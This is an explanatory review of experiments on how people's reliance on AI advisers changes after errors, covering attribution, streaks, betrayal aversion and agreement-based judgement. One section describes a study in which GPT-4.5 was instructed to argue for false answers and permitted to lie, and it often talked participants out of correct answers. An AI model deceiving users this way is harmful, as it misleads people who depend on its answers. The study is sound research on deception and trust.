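People who react little to an AI's errors on average could still react strongly to the worst ones. In July 2026, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* reported an unplanned check for this, using an experiment in which 377 people judged 160 photographs of faces. For each face, participants stated the probability that the person was over 21, saw whether an AI rated the person as more likely over or under 21, and could then revise their answer.

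Participants never learned the true ages, so an "obvious mistake" here is one that the participant believed the AI had made. The experimenters counted one whenever a participant was at least 90% sure of their answer, the AI contradicted it, and the participant then moved their answer by no more than 5 points. They also required that the participant had moved their answer at least once before. This happened 3,122 times, in about 5% of rounds. "Updating" in this study means changing the answer about the face, whereas in the three-task experiment it means changing the belief about the AI.

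In the round after an obvious mistake by the AI, people revised their answer 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other rounds. Most of this gap probably comes from differences between people rather than from the mistake itself. People who rarely revise their answers are the most likely to stand firm against the AI, so they account for most of the cases counted as mistakes, and they would have revised little in the next round anyway.

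For example, suppose one person revises 5% of their answers and another 40%, and neither reacts to mistakes. If the first accounts for eight of every ten mistakes, the revision rate will be about 12% after a mistake and about 23% in other rounds. That difference is close to the one in the real data, even though neither person lost faith in the AI.

The experimenters then compared each person with themselves and adjusted for the round, the recommendation and the person's first answer. The difference shrank from about 11 percentage points to 0.7 and was no longer significant (p = 0.184). The average size of the revision didn't differ significantly either. People still moved 0.7 points less towards the AI's verdict after a mistake (p = 0.021), but this is weak evidence because it is one result among three measures, with no analysis plan set in advance.

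The comparison could miss a lasting reaction, because someone who stopped listening to the AI for good after an obvious mistake would make revisions equally rarely in the next round and in all later ones. There is little sign that this happened, since people responded to the AI in much the same way in the first 80 rounds as in the last 80.

This seems to conflict with the four experiments by Müller-Trede and colleagues, in which blatant mistakes clearly reduced reliance. The results may differ because people could be more certain of a blatant mistake, which almost anybody can recognise. In the face experiment, participants were right only 62% of the time before they saw the advice, against 76% for the AI, so the AI must have been right in many of the cases classed as "obvious mistakes". Participants seem to have sensed that they could be wrong. When they had put the chance that a person was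 over 21 at 10% or less and the AI disagreed, they raised it from 2.5% to 31.8% on average. The cases that count as obvious mistakes are the exceptions in which they stuck to their original judgment.

In one experiment, Müller-Trede and colleagues increased participants' expertise, which made the participants less inclined to avoid an algorithm that had made blatant mistakes.

### From one task to the next

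In the three-task experiment, people carried over some of their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. People whose belief about the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. For example, someone who finished the grammar task believing the AI was 60% accurate would start the picture task 6 to 8 points above someone who finished it at 40%.

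Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational and say that people should start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard seems too strict. The AI was the same in all three tasks, and a system that is good at one thing is often good at another. If a person thinks the AI's accuracies in two tasks correlate at 0.3 to 0.4, raising their estimate for one by 10 points should raise their estimate for the other by 3 or 4. The participants couldn't know that the experimenters had set the accuracies separately.

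It is also unclear how much of the link is carry-over, because some people expect more of any AI in any task. Each additional point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation went with a starting belief 8.4 points higher. People who expect more of AI will finish one task and start the next with a high belief, even if the first task did not affect them.

One way to remove these differences is to compare each person only with themselves. When Biswas and colleagues did so, the 3 to 4 points fell to 0.4 and were no longer statistically significant. But this test probably underestimates any real carry-over. Each person switched tasks only twice, so the test measures whether their starting belief rose from the second task to the third when their final belief had risen from the first to the second. Someone who happened to start the second task with a high belief would probably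 also finish it with a higher one. Their starting belief would then tend to fall just when their final belief had risen.

The random order of the tasks allows a better test of carry-over. Chance decided whether the AI had been right 30%, 60% or 90% of the time in a person's previous task. For each additional 10 points of accuracy in that task, the starting belief in the next was 0.9 points higher. Having just done the AI's best task instead of its worst therefore raised expectations by about 5 points. Personal differences can't explain this, so some carry-over was real, though modest. The tasks themselves may still have contributed to it, because the AI always did best with pictures and worst with grammar.

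A belief about an AI that people carry over from one task to another does the most harm when they have no chance to correct it. In this experiment, participants saw the right answer after every item and could revise a mistaken first impression within a few rounds. Someone who has found a chat assistant excellent at correcting prose and then asks it a medical question may never find out whether the answer was right.

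### From one system to another

The failure of one system can also affect what people expect of another. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people about algorithms in government. In Arkansas, for instance, a system that allocated disability benefits had wrongly cut people's hours of care. Participants learned that either an algorithm or a human official had failed, then judged how likely another algorithm or another official was to fail. They generalised more from one algorithm to another than from one official to another.

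Longoni and colleagues argue that this happens because people see algorithms as outsiders, and tend to see outsiders as more alike than members of their own group. In a preliminary survey, 300 people rated how much various algorithms and officials belonged to their own group, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 1.86 for the algorithms and 5.34 for the officials.

These experiments measured expectations and people's willingness to apply for public services, not reliance on an AI's estimates. Longoni and colleagues chose these measures because citizens can usually decide only whether to make a claim, not whether an algorithm or an official handles it. The harm therefore differs from that in the forecasting experiments, because a person who doesn't apply for a benefit they are entitled to loses all of it, even if the system that would have handled the claim works well.

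The participants also only read about failures. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, designed an experiment in which people work with several algorithms on different tasks. According to Biswas and colleagues, seeing one algorithm perform badly made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Richardson and colleagues attribute this to a drop in people's belief in what humans and AI can achieve together. Willingness to use an algorithm is a closer measure of reliance, but Biswas and colleagues' summary doesn't give the size of the effect.

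How much one system's failure should lower trust in another depends on what the two have in common. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies either buy their systems from various contractors or build their own, so a fault in one is weak evidence of a fault in another. But when two services run on the same underlying model, a person who sees one fail has good reason to be more careful with the other, even if they have different names and do different jobs.

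## Luck or skill: how people read an AI's hits and misses

A person should trust an AI's next forecast less if its last miss showed a lack of skill, but not if the miss was pure bad luck. The few relevant experiments suggest that people interpret an AI's record much as they interpret a human forecaster's, and quite differently from a series of dice rolls. The experiments give little support to the idea that people excuse human errors as accidents but treat an algorithm's errors as proof that it is bad.

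Psychologists call the search for an outcome's cause *attribution*. Yokoi and Nakayachi (2021), in *When people are defeated by artificial intelligence in a competition task*, use a scheme by the psychologist Bernard Weiner. It sorts causes by whether they lie inside or outside whoever succeeded or failed, and by whether they last. An AI's misses could fit it like this:

| Cause of the miss | Inside the AI? | Lasting? | Trust in the next forecast should |
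|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Yes | Yes | Fall |
| A fault that the developers will fix | Yes | No | Recover once they fix it |
| A hard kind of case | No | Yes | Fall for similar cases |
| Bad luck | No | No | Stay the same |

People seem to consider how difficult a case was when they judge an AI's errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Papenmeier and colleagues found that people thought a model was less accurate if its errors were on tasks described as "easy" rather than "difficult" or "impossible". This is sensible, because an AI that fails at easy cases will probably fail at hard ones too.

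### What a run of misses means

Someone who blames luck can still misjudge the next estimate. Suppose a driver knows from thousands of trips that an app's arrival times are good enough 80% of the time, and the app then misses three times in a row. If the misses were luck, the chance of a good estimate on the next trip is still 80%. A driver who thinks a good estimate is now "due" puts the chance higher, which is the *gambler's fallacy*. A driver who thinks the app is on a bad run puts it lower, which is the counterpart of the *hot-hand belief* that a streak of successes will continue.

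A driver with less experience should also lower their expectations of the app after three misses, but their reason is that the app may be less accurate than they thought. The order of the results doesn't affect this ordinary learning, so checking whether order matters helps to distinguish it from a belief in streaks. If a driver judges the app differently after three misses followed by five good estimates than after the same results in reverse, they must expect streaks or reversals, or suspect that the app has changed.

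The idea of the hot hand comes from basketball. In 1985, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky reported that almost all players and coaches believed in it, although shooting records showed no sign of it. According to *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2019), Miller and Sanjurjo later found a bias in the usual way of measuring streaks in short records.

Short records of pure chance look as if results tend to reverse. When a fair coin is tossed three times, six of the eight possible sequences contain a toss that comes straight after a head. The share of such tosses that are heads, calculated for each sequence and then averaged across the six, is 5/12, or about 42%, rather than 50%. A player whose record looks like chance may therefore really have had hot streaks. *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2019) concludes that players and coaches may still misjudge the hot hand, but that the evidence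 doesn't clearly show it. The same bias would affect someone who logs a handful of an AI's answers and checks how often a hit follows a hit.

*Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design* (2020) reports that people tend to attribute runs of the same result to human skill and results that alternate often to chance. But runs are also common in random sequences. For example, eight tosses of a fair coin include a run of at least four identical results 37% of the time. An AI whose errors are random will sometimes make several in a row, and users could easily mistake this for a loss of skill.

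### The same record from an AI, a person and dice

In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) tested whether people read identical records differently depending on their source. They recruited 900 people through Prolific and, as planned, excluded the fastest 5% and the slowest 5%, which left 810. Each person saw 24 records of eight results, each a success or a failure. For each record, they decided whether to count on the ninth result being a success. One decision, drawn at random, paid 75 pence if it was right.

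One group learned that the results came from ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot predicting whether share prices would rise or fall. Another learned that a person had made the predictions. A third learned that the results were dice rolls, which counted as successes if they beat an unknown threshold.

To measure the response to the success rate, Herold and colleagues paired each record of mostly successes (five or six out of eight) with the same record with successes and failures swapped. To measure the response to streaks, they paired records with the same results in reverse order, so that the successes came late instead of early. A reaction of 1 means someone always counted on a success after the first record in a pair and never after the second. A reaction of 0 means the difference between the records didn't affect, on average, whether they counted on a success.

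| Comparison | Dice | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly successes against mostly failures | 0.296 | 0.560 | 0.608 |
| Late successes against early successes | −0.136 | About 0 | About 0 |

People reacted almost twice as strongly to the AI's success rate as to the dice's. They counted on the AI or the human a little over 20% of the time after mostly failures and about 80% of the time after mostly successes. They counted on the dice about 40% of the time after mostly failures and 65% after mostly successes.

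The gap between the AI and the human is much less certain. It was significant in a regression but not in a direct comparison of the two groups. The regression accounted for differences in how optimistic people were, but not in how strongly they reacted to a record, so it may overstate how certain the gap is.

Herold and colleagues attribute the AI's middle position to how much intention people see behind the results. Earlier research found that people expect success to continue when it seems to come from skill or purpose, and expect reversals when it seems to come from a mechanical process. An AI is a machine, but it appears to pursue a goal, so people may treat it as "quasi-human". A simpler explanation is that people think human forecasters vary more in skill than AI models do. If so, they would learn more from eight results about an unknown person than about ChatGPT, whatever they think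 of machines' intentions.

On average, people responded to streaks the same way for the AI and the human, which fits either explanation. Someone trying only to judge a forecaster's skill should ignore the order of hits and misses, and on average people did so for both. But with the dice, successes late in a sequence made them expect a failure, as the gambler's fallacy predicts.

The averages near zero may hide some errors. In an unplanned analysis, people with lower scores on reasoning tests relied somewhat less on both the AI and the human after late successes, while those with higher scores hardly reacted. The regression also showed a slight tendency to expect reversals from the AI. There was no sign of a general hot-hand belief about either forecaster. However, Herold and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Powdthavee and Riyanto in which people paid for predictions of obviously random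 events after seeing a short run of correct ones.

People reacted least to the dice record, although it was the most informative. They knew that the dice threshold stayed the same throughout each record, so many successes suggested a low threshold. If each threshold was equally likely, six successes in eight rolls imply a 70% chance that the next roll will succeed, and two successes imply 30%. By contrast, whether a share rises or falls on a given day is close to a coin toss, so a few correct predictions are weak evidence of skill. People seem to have concluded that they could learn nothing from dice rolls, although past rolls can be informative when the odds are unknown.

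People gave yes-or-no answers, so the experiment can't show whether they over-corrected. A drop in someone's estimate from 51% to 49% changes their answer just as a drop from 70% to 30% does, and the table shows only how often people changed their answers.

*A Jagged Little Pill* (Kormylo, 2023) summarises a common explanation for algorithm aversion: people may think that human errors are random but that an algorithm's error shows the whole system is flawed. If that were true here, a poor record should have counted against the AI more than against the human. In the regression, people were instead slightly less willing to count on the human after mostly failures. But people don't expect perfect predictions of share prices, so an algorithm's errors might still count for more on tasks where they expect it to be nearly faultless.

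In the second stage, participants learned how many of their 24 decisions had been right, then chose an AI or a human as the source of one more record. Many of the records had been followed by a success on one occasion and a failure on another, so Herold and colleagues could decide at random who would tend to score well, without deceiving anyone.

In the AI group, 65% of people with favourable outcomes stayed with the AI, compared with 47% of those with unfavourable ones. In the human group, 25% and 12% respectively stayed with the human. The two drops, of 18 and 13 points, did not differ significantly. A bad result due largely to chance seems to have led some people to abandon their source, but there was no clear sign that this effect was larger for the AI. However, the scores measured how well participants had judged the records, not how well the AI or the human had predicted share prices.

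### After following bad advice

Losing money on an adviser's wrong prediction may feel different from only watching the prediction fail. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 people to imagine buying airline tickets, a winter jacket and shares. The advice came from an AI algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. In half of the cases the buyer followed wrong advice, and in the other half the buyer rejected correct advice. Participants rated their regret, their disappointment and their willingness to use the same adviser again, each from 1 to 5.

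| What happened | Willingness to reuse the algorithm | Willingness to reuse the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 1.86 | 2.04 |
| Rejected right advice | 3.56 | 3.95 |

People preferred the expert overall, but there was no sign that they did so more strongly after an error. Their preference was smaller after wrong advice than after right advice, and after wrong advice it was not statistically significant. Regret and disappointment after wrong advice also didn't differ significantly between the advisers, though the questions measured these emotions unreliably.

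The study can't rule out that people forgive algorithms less. Given the margin of error, the 0.18-point gap after wrong advice could be anywhere from about −0.10 to +0.46. Both ratings were also close to the bottom of the scale, which left little room for the algorithm to be rated lower.

Ticket and share prices depend heavily on events that nobody can foresee, but the low ratings suggest that people made little allowance for bad luck with either adviser. That may be reasonable, since the stories gave them no track record to weigh against the one miss. The study didn't measure willingness before the advice failed, so it doesn't show how far willingness fell. Because the buyers always followed wrong advice and rejected right advice, the study also can't show how much of the difference between the rows came from the advice being wrong and how much from the buyer having followed it.

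### When the adviser may have a motive

People may forgive an adviser's accidental error but not one that benefits the adviser. In *Till Tech Do Us Part*, Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues (2025) studied *betrayal aversion*, a strong dislike of having one's trust violated, beyond any concern about losing money. In their main experiment, 275 participants played 40 rounds of an investment game. In each round, they either chose how much to invest or let an adviser decide.

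The adviser was either an algorithm or a business student whom participants met on a video call. Both gave the same advice, from the same formula. Participants read that people who used the adviser earned more on average. After ten rounds, some participants read that the adviser would occasionally make an accidental error. Others read that its interests differed from theirs, and that it would occasionally invest too much even when the market didn't clearly justify it. The rest received no warning. The table shows how often people used the adviser in the remaining 30 rounds.

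| Warning | Human adviser | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 40.6% |
| Accidental errors | 45.2% | 48.9% |
| Self-interested decisions | 29.1% | 46.2% |

The warning about self-interest reduced use of the human adviser by 16 percentage points but did not reduce use of the algorithm. People who avoided the human earned less, because the advice was better than their own decisions. Participants with a human adviser earned about $2.15 (about 20%) less if they had received the warning. This estimate is uncertain (p = 0.072), and participants with an algorithm showed no such loss. A second experiment with 123 students found a similar loss of $2.13 with a human adviser (p = 0.003) and again no significant fall in use of the algorithm.

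Participants in this experiment reacted to a warning rather than an error they had seen, so the result doesn't directly contradict the greater loss of confidence in the model that Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015. It does show that people aren't always harsher on algorithms. A selfish motive is likely to last, so it gives people a reason to expect more bad advice. Participants may have found it hard to imagine an algorithm with such a motive, although a company that earns money from trades could build one that encourages too much trading.

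The video call may also have mattered, because people who had met the student may have felt more betrayed than they would have by a human adviser they had never seen. The comparison was between an algorithm and a person participants had met, so people might respond differently to an algorithm that chats in a friendly voice.

The warning about accidental errors, the experiment's closest test of luck, did not reduce use of either adviser. This suggests that people can accept occasional errors when they are warned about them and have no reason to suspect a motive. Such warnings might therefore keep people relying on a good AI, though the experiment doesn't show how they would react if they then suffered a large loss.

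What people are used to also affects how harshly they judge errors. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, ran two studies with 1,199 people. Participants judged algorithmic errors more harshly than human ones, but this difference shrank or reversed when the algorithm was the conventional choice. The harsher judgement may therefore partly be a reaction to an unusual choice, and it could weaken as AI becomes the normal way to do a task.

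### Errors that people expect the AI to correct

A miss can also be a poor guide to future performance if the AI is likely to improve. The idea that people avoid algorithms because algorithms can't learn goes back to a 1979 paper by Dawes, according to Dietvorst and colleagues. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) tested it in seven preregistered studies in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*. They found that people tended to avoid algorithmic advice because they assumed that algorithms, unlike humans, couldn't learn from mistakes. Telling people that an algorithm could learn made them more willing to trust and choose it.

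Suppose an app gives good estimates 80% of the time when it works properly and 50% of the time when it has a fault. After a miss, a driver thinks there is a 40% chance of a fault. The chance that the next estimate is good is then

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

If the driver expects half of such faults to be gone by the next trip, the chance of a fault falls to 20%, and the chance of a good estimate rises to 74%. The miss now lowers the driver's expectation by 6 points instead of 12. If the driver were certain that the app would correct any fault, the miss wouldn't lower the expectation at all.

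The driver would then reach the same conclusion as if they had blamed luck, but for a different reason. Unlike bad luck, a fault continues until somebody fixes it, so a driver who wrongly expects the app to learn will keep excusing an error that comes back every day.

*Preventing algorithm aversion* tested a simple "learning" label in five studies with 1,167 people, who could earn money on financial or healthcare tasks. People used labeled algorithms more than unlabeled ones, which supports Reich and colleagues' finding in decisions with real consequences. But the label is a good reason to rely on an algorithm only if the algorithm becomes more accurate. A user who sees the same kind of error again after an update should trust the label less.

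An algorithm's ability to learn doesn't always make people more forgiving. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) found that consumers forgave a brand less for harm caused by its algorithm when the algorithm used machine learning or seemed more human. This may not contradict Reich and colleagues, because consumers can blame a company for the harm and still expect its algorithm to do better next time. A company that advertises how well its AI learns may make people both more willing to use it and angrier when it fails.

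### Few studies ask about luck directly

In most of these studies, researchers infer what people think caused an error from what those people do next. This is risky because different explanations can lead to the same behaviour. Someone who keeps using an AI after a miss may blame luck, expect a correction, or have no better option.

In three experiments with 74, 788 and 500 people, Yokoi and Nakayachi had participants lose a game to an opponent described as an AI or as a human, then rate how far luck, effort and each side's ability explained the result. Participants mostly named their own and their opponent's ability, whichever opponent they thought they had faced, although Yokoi and Nakayachi had expected them to blame luck less after losing to an AI. These results provide little evidence of how people explain an AI's misses, because they concern games the opponent won. The game was also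 one of logic, which leaves little room for luck, and in the first experiment the program always had a winning strategy.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) examined how people assign responsibility. On average, participants rated an AI higher than a human for causing an outcome (73 against 60) and for foreseeability (63 against 55), but blamed the two about equally. Of these measures, foreseeability is the most closely related to luck, because people usually call a bad outcome unlucky when nobody could have foreseen it. But someone can expect an app to be wrong about one trip in five and still attribute any particular error to chance.

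*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* (2026) describes a planned experiment on how programmers explain an AI's bad advice. The AI suggests code with the wrong column names because it hasn't seen the data file. Programmers can blame the AI model or the missing information. The researchers expect people who know more about AI to follow less of the bad advice and to return more readily to good advice in the next task. They also cite an earlier study in which employees blamed failures such as faulty software for 74% of critical incidents with computers.

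Missing information isn't bad luck either, since the programmer can supply it, and the error may return if they don't. None of these studies had people say how much of an AI's miss they put down to chance. Researchers could test this directly by asking people after each miss, then checking whether those who blame chance trust the next forecast as much as before or think a success is due.

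## A chat assistant that is always wrong, with and without the correct answers shown

People can judge whether an AI's error was bad luck only if they know it made one. When they ask a chat assistant a question, they usually don't know the answer and often never find out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared people who saw the correct answer after each conversation with people who didn't. Those who saw it followed an assistant that had always been right far more often than one that had always been wrong. For the others, the assistant's record made no clear difference. The study's design probably contributed to this second result by removing a clue that people otherwise use, namely how often the AI agrees with them.

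### Four conversations and a test

Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability or logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and participants had to say whether the jar is half full on day 5 or day 9. The correct answer is day 9. Many of the questions had counterintuitive answers, and in the first experiment people got 49% of them right, no better than guessing.

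Participants then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor" and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, with instructions to argue for a particular answer and permission to lie. Participants read only that the advisor might not always be correct.

The first four conversations established the assistant's track record. Each was about an answer that the participant had given with high confidence, and two of these answers were right and two were wrong. A helpful assistant argued for the correct answer in all four conversations, a mixed one in two and an unhelpful one in none. In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the assistant always argued against the participant's first answer.

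| Experiment | Participants | Correct answers shown | Test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | One the person was unsure about |
| 2 | 128 students | No | One the person was unsure about |
| 3 | 420 students | To half of them | One the person had right and was very sure about |
| 4 | 386 adults online, of whom 263 received advice | Yes | One the person was usually sure about, right or wrong |

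In Experiment 1, 95% of people adopted the helpful assistant's answer to the test question, compared with 80% for the mixed assistant and 61% for the unhelpful one. In Experiment 2, which did not show participants the correct answers, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. The two experiments took place at different times, so the participants may have differed in other ways.

Experiment 3 removed this doubt because participants were randomly assigned to see the correct answers or not. It was also a harder test for the assistant, which had to talk people out of a correct answer they were, on average, 95% confident in. The table shows how often it succeeded.

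| Assistant's record | Correct answers shown | Not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The difference of 10 points in the last column is well within what chance could produce (p = 0.351).

The 67% who followed the helpful assistant all ended up with a wrong answer, but many of them may have reasoned well. People's confidence was a poor guide on these questions: 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Take someone who starts out believing that the assistant is right 80% of the time, with a prior strength of 5. Four correct answers raise this to 89%, and four errors lower it to 44%. If their own confident answer has a 55% chance of being right, and their errors are independent of the assistant's, a disagreement should change that chance as follows:

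| Assistant's record | Chance that the person's own answer is right |
|---|---|
| Always right | 13% |
| Always wrong | 60% |

So this person should switch in the first case and stay in the second. If their 95% confidence had been justified, they should have stayed in both cases.

People who never saw the correct answers had little besides the assistant's arguments to show them which assistant they had, so following both equally wasn't necessarily a mistake. In the introductory conversations of Experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with these people, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it argued for the truth and 48% of the time if it argued for a falsehood. But resisting its false claims in those conversations didn't make people warier of it in the test.

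Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The researchers find this worrying. But confident answers were often wrong, so some reluctance to judge the adviser unreliable seems sensible.

### Reliance that starts high

People relied heavily on the assistant from the first conversation. The experimenters had expected them to be wary at first and to defer to it once it had proved reliable. The next table shows how often the assistant persuaded people who disagreed with it in Experiment 1, where everyone saw the correct answers.

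| Assistant | First conversation | Fourth conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 80% | 95% |
| Mixed | 77% | 54% |
| Unhelpful | 56% | 35% |

When participants in Experiment 2 were not shown the correct answers, these figures did not change systematically. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI assistants and lose it rather than gain it.

Bayes' rule predicts much of this. For the person who starts at 80% with a prior strength of 5, four successes add 9 points and four failures subtract 36.

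It still seems a little too strong to say that reliance is "lost rather than gained", because reliance that starts at 80% has little room to grow. On the harder test in Experiment 3, 67% of people followed a helpful assistant whose answers they had seen confirmed, compared with 38% of those who had received equally good advice without confirmation. Each group had roughly 50 people, and chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. In Experiment 4's planned comparison, the rise from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the test was not statistically significant. But the adviser had mostly argued for true answers in those first conversations, and did so only half the time in the test. In a fairer but unplanned comparison, the rise was from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041).

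In Experiment 1, 61% of participants followed the unhelpful assistant after four confirmed errors. The experiment can't show how many people reacted too little to those errors, because it didn't measure how strong their prior beliefs about the assistant were. Those who followed it had very little confidence in their own answers, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people would have switched by chance. If someone was guessing and had initially believed that the assistant was right 80% of the time, with a prior strength above about 7, they would still think it more likely to be right than wrong after four errors. Regular users of chat assistants could easily have a prior that strong.

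### One-line hints and human advisers

Half the participants in Experiment 3 saw a single line instead of having a conversation. The line was labelled as coming from the AI assistant and gave its answer without reasons. These hints changed 17% of answers to the test question, while conversations changed 42%.

When people saw the correct answers, they followed hints from a helpful assistant 25% of the time and from an unhelpful one 6% of the time. That gap is smaller in percentage points than the gap for conversations, but the odds of following the assistant fell by a similar factor in both. Jones and colleagues infer that people may simply learn whether the assistant's answer is a good or bad sign, and that conversation makes the assistant more persuasive without making people give more weight to its record. The evidence is mixed, because changes in confidence depended slightly more on the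 record after a conversation (p = 0.049).

In Experiment 4, some people talked to GPT-5, a newer model, and others to a fellow participant with the same instructions to argue for a given answer. Across all rounds, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. These figures include rounds in which the adviser had agreed with them from the start. In the test, where the adviser always disagreed, the results were:

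| Adviser | Always right before | Right half the time before |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 51% | 45% |

Nobody told participants whether their adviser was an AI or a human, so this does not show a preference for machines. Most of those who talked to the AI recognised it as one. About half of those who talked to a human thought it was an AI, and they were hardly more likely to follow the advice than the rest of that group.

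The quality of the arguments is a more likely explanation. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. Even when arguing for a true answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. These advisers were ordinary participants who often did not know why the answer was correct, so the comparison is weak evidence about human experts.

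The human advisers' poor explanations may also be why a good record made only the AI seem more reliable. People noticed that the helpful human advisers were seldom wrong but didn't rate them as more reliable for it, perhaps because a correct answer with a muddled explanation can look like luck.

### Confidence in the first answer

The surer people were of their first answer, the harder it was to change their minds. Jones and colleagues combined the conversations from all four experiments in which the AI's record couldn't have influenced how true its current claim was. They estimated how often it would persuade someone who disagreed with it:

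| Confidence in the first answer | First answer correct | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 83% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% |

When people were 50% confident in their answer, they were as easy to lead away from the truth as towards it. High confidence protected correct answers more than wrong ones, perhaps because people who know why they are right can spot the flaw in a false argument. This protection did not appear with one-line hints. People also lack it when they most need it, because they tend to ask an assistant about things they are unsure of.

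People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

### An assistant that argues for falsehoods

On a two-option question, random guessing is right half the time. To be wrong every time, an AI must have the right answer and argue against it, as the unhelpful assistant did. Participants couldn't tell that this was deliberate. In Experiment 1, they rated honest error and intentional deception as about equally likely explanations for the assistant's false statements.

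Results for a lying assistant may not carry over to one that makes honest mistakes. An AI might be more persuasive when it can choose its own answer. GPT-4.5 also stopped defending some of its assigned falsehoods, and did so more often in later conversations. On the sourdough question, this happened more than half the time. Some people who kept a correct answer in the Experiment 3 test therefore did so after the assistant had conceded.

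With two-option questions, people also can't see how wrong an answer is. Jones and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people guessed the years of historical events and could tell good advisers from bad ones without seeing the correct answers. For example, someone who doesn't know what year the US constitution dates from can still recognize that 1450 is far off and judge the adviser accordingly.

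The experiments covered only five short conversations in one sitting, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. People who use an assistant for months will probably discover some of its errors, though not necessarily the ones that matter most.

### Judging the AI by whether it agrees

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when correct answers are scarce, people judge an AI by comparing its answers with their own. If the AI agrees with them on questions where they feel sure, they conclude that it is good.

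In their first experiment, 301 people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again, a task much like the one Ahn and colleagues used to study feedback in repeated predictions. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. Nobody learned the true outcomes. For each of the first 20 cases, an earlier group had been confident and had mostly agreed on the answer. The majority answer was correct in 14 of these cases and wrong in 6.

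Lu and Yin created three models that were each right in 14 of the 20 cases but differed in how often they agreed with the majority. The table compares the models that agreed most and least often.

| | Low agreement | High agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the majority | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Right where the majority was right | 8 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Right where the majority was wrong | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

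The high-agreement model made the same mistake in all six cases where most people were wrong, so its advice could hardly have helped them. The low-agreement model was right in all six.

Everyone then judged ten more cases that people tend to find difficult, and all three models made the same predictions. When they disagreed with the model, people who had worked with the high-agreement model were more likely to switch to its answer than the low-agreement group, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought their model was more accurate, competent and reliable, although the two models had been equally accurate.

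In the second experiment, 466 people received a single piece of feedback after the first 20 cases: the model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. Their later reliance depended on that figure, and how often the model had agreed with them no longer had a clear effect. People relied slightly less on an accurate model if it had usually agreed with them than if it had often disagreed, but this difference was not significant.

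Lu and Yin suggest that people who learn that a model is accurate may take its disagreement as a sign that they are inaccurate. The arithmetic supports that inference. If a model is right 80% of the time and agrees with someone on half the cases, that person was right in at most 70% of them. If it agrees with someone else on 80% of the cases, that person was right in at least 60% of them and possibly all, and so has less reason to rely on the model.

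The third experiment, with 402 people, varied how sure people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with it when they felt sure reduced their reliance only if they had also felt sure when they agreed. This result is less certain because the groups also differed in how often they agreed with the model, and the analysis had to leave out about a quarter of the participants.

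### When both make the same mistake

Using agreement as a substitute for accuracy isn't foolish. If a person is right with probability h, an AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then on two-option questions they agree with probability

h·a + (1 − h)(1 − a)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong.

| Person's accuracy | Agreement with an AI that is right 60% of the time | Agreement with one that is right 80% of the time |
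|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 54% | 62% |
| 90% | 58% | 74% |

A knowledgeable person can therefore tell a good AI from a poor one by how often it agrees with them. For someone who is right 70% of the time, the two AIs' agreement rates differ by only 8 points, which would take many questions to notice. Someone who is guessing can't use agreement to tell the two apart.

All of this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose a person is right on 70 of 100 questions, and one AI makes the same 30 mistakes, so it always agrees with them. A second AI is right on 80 questions, with independent errors, and agrees with the person on about 62. If the person takes their own answers as correct, they will think the first AI is 100% accurate and the second about 62%. They will then prefer the first AI, which corrects none of their mistakes, to the second, which would correct about 24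 of the 30.

Shared mistakes are likely when a person and an AI have learned from the same sources. Jones and colleagues asked, for example, about the popular but false belief that sinks drain in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. A user who held this belief would think an AI was right if it repeated the mistake and wrong if it gave the correct answer.

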